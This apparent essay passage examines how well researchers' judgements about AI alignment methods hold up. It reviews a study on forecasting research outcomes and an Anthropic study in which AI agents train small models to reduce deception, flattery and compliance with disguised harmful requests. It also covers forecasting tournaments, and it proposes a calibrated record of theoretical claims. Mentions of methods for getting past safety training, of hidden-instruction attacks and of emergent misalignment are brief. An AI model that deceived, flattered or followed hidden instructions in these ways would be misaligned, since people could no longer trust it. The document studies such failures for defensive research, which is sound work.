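Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a larger number of judgements in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways to get past a model's safety training. Forecasters read a description of each method without its results and predicted which did better on most of a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. The June 2025 version of the paper has 1,585 test pairs, and the later conference version has 1,444.

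Human experts judged only 45 of the pairs. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Wen and colleagues discarded the three answers from people who had already read about both methods.

The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected from guessing. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 older pairs was right for 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 35% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 77% for the model. The experts could be somewhat better than chance, and the gap between them and the model could be luck.

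The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, so the 75% figure is weak evidence that the experts share a view of what works.

Wen and colleagues also examined pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had lost, and report that the experts often chose it. This does not show that complexity is a bad sign, because in pairs selected this way, favouring the complex method could only lower an expert's accuracy.

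The result should still worry anyone who relies on expert intuition about methods. The experts worked in their own fields on questions with definite answers, and nothing in the design favoured the model except its training. But published comparisons are often close, and the winner may depend on details that a summary leaves out. None of the questions was about whether a theory was true. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a larger dataset of the same kind, built from public leaderboards, with the same limit.

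### Human ideas against automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is closer to alignment. In this study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents at a time, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods and reading one another's results.

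For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

They combined the benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

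For comparison, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

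Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise an idea after seeing how it did and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas there were only about four human ideas per failure. If people and agents produced equally good ideas, with scores following the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four about 1.0 above it. The agents would then win most of the time without having better judgement.

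The study could have tested judgement, but nobody ranked the ideas beforehand or forecast which would score well. A second expert checked each submission for soundness and clarity. The closest thing to a prediction was that each researcher chose the failure they felt most confident of reducing. If every reviewer had also written down a probability that the idea would beat the untrained model, the study would have produced 30 advance predictions by alignment researchers with almost no extra effort.

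Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, one each, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. This is only weak evidence that the researchers' judgement about direction added little, because the agents were free to abandon the human idea and those in both sets had read the same literature.

In one of their side experiments, which is more relevant to theory, agents trained a model against a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed only 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Chen and colleagues write that how well a method generalises is "hard to foresee before running the experiment", but safety assessments depend on this kind of foresight.

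### Reviews and forecasts of AI progress

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) had agents work on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. They may well have been right, but the study can't establish how reliable their judgement is, because it covers only two cases and includes no later test of the rejected work.

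Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against outcomes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI about a 9% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it about 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. People tend to cite this question because the forecasters did badly on it, so it overstates how poor they are in general. It also tests a different skill from judging alignment, since a researcher can foresee how quickly models will improve at mathematics and be wrong about whether capable models will resist correction, or the reverse.

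### A record of judgements on theory

The field lacks a record of researchers' probabilities for theoretical claims about alignment, with the outcomes added later. Without one, neither critics nor defenders can give the field's error rate.

Organisers could build such a record by drawing claims at random from papers. They would have to fix the list before collecting any opinions and before any of the claims became famous for failing. They could model the project on the preregistered plan in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which is to sample at least 30 alignment papers from four areas and have two people code each one. The coding covers how researchers worked, not whether they were right, and so far one person has coded ten papers in a pilot. The four areas are all experimental, so the organisers would need to add conceptual work.

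The list should include claims that nearly everyone expects to hold, for example that training on insecure code will also produce malicious answers in the next generation of models. If the organisers kept only the controversial claims, they would learn how researchers do on hard questions but not how often accepted claims fail.

Each claim needs a named test and a deadline. "Capable agents behave coherently" has neither, so it could not be settled. A better claim would be that, on a specified test of consistent choices, the leading models of 2029 will violate the independence condition less often than those of 2026. Two people who had not proposed the claims would judge each result, and the organisers would publish the claims that nobody could settle along with the others.

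Researchers would then give a probability for each claim, with a sentence or two of reasons. The reasons matter because someone can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument, as Galileo did when he argued from the tides that the earth moves. For claims that offer several explanations, the form should include "none of these", so that researchers can estimate the chance that nobody has thought of the right one. Emergent misalignment would have belonged under "none of these".

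### How many claims it would take

If researchers are calibrated, about 10% of the claims they rate 90% likely will turn out false. If 30% do, they are badly overconfident. The organisers could set a cut-off between these two rates and judge the researchers overconfident if the share of false claims exceeds it. The table shows how often this test would give the wrong answer, assuming that the claims turn out true or false independently.

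| Resolved claims | Conclude overconfidence at | Calibrated researchers wrongly called overconfident | Overconfident researchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or more errors | 26% | 15% |
| 25 | 5 or more errors | 10% | 9% |
| 40 | 8 or more errors | 4% | 6% |

About 40 resolved claims would be enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 30% one, and 25 would give a reasonable indication. Comparing two kinds of claim requires more. If conceptual claims fail 30% of the time and experimental ones 10%, the organisers would need about 62 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

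Several claims may rest on one theory and fail together. If claims came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number needed would rise from 40 to 76. The organisers would also have to list many more claims than they expect to use. If researchers gave about a 90% probability to a third of the claims, and a third of those were settled by the deadline, 40 usable results would require listing 360 claims, or about 680 with the correlation.

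Rating the 360 claims would not take much work. If five researchers rated each claim and spent nine minutes on each, as Wen and colleagues' experts did, they would need about 270 hours in total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic's study paid its human researchers, this would cost about $41,000, not including the cost of writing the claims and running the tests.

The harder problem is that the most important claims, about systems far beyond human ability, would resolve last, so the settled claims would mostly concern weaker models. The organisers could also ask researchers to derive shorter-term predictions from each long-term claim and record them. But a good score on the shorter-term predictions would support the long-term claim only to the extent that both follow from the same theory.
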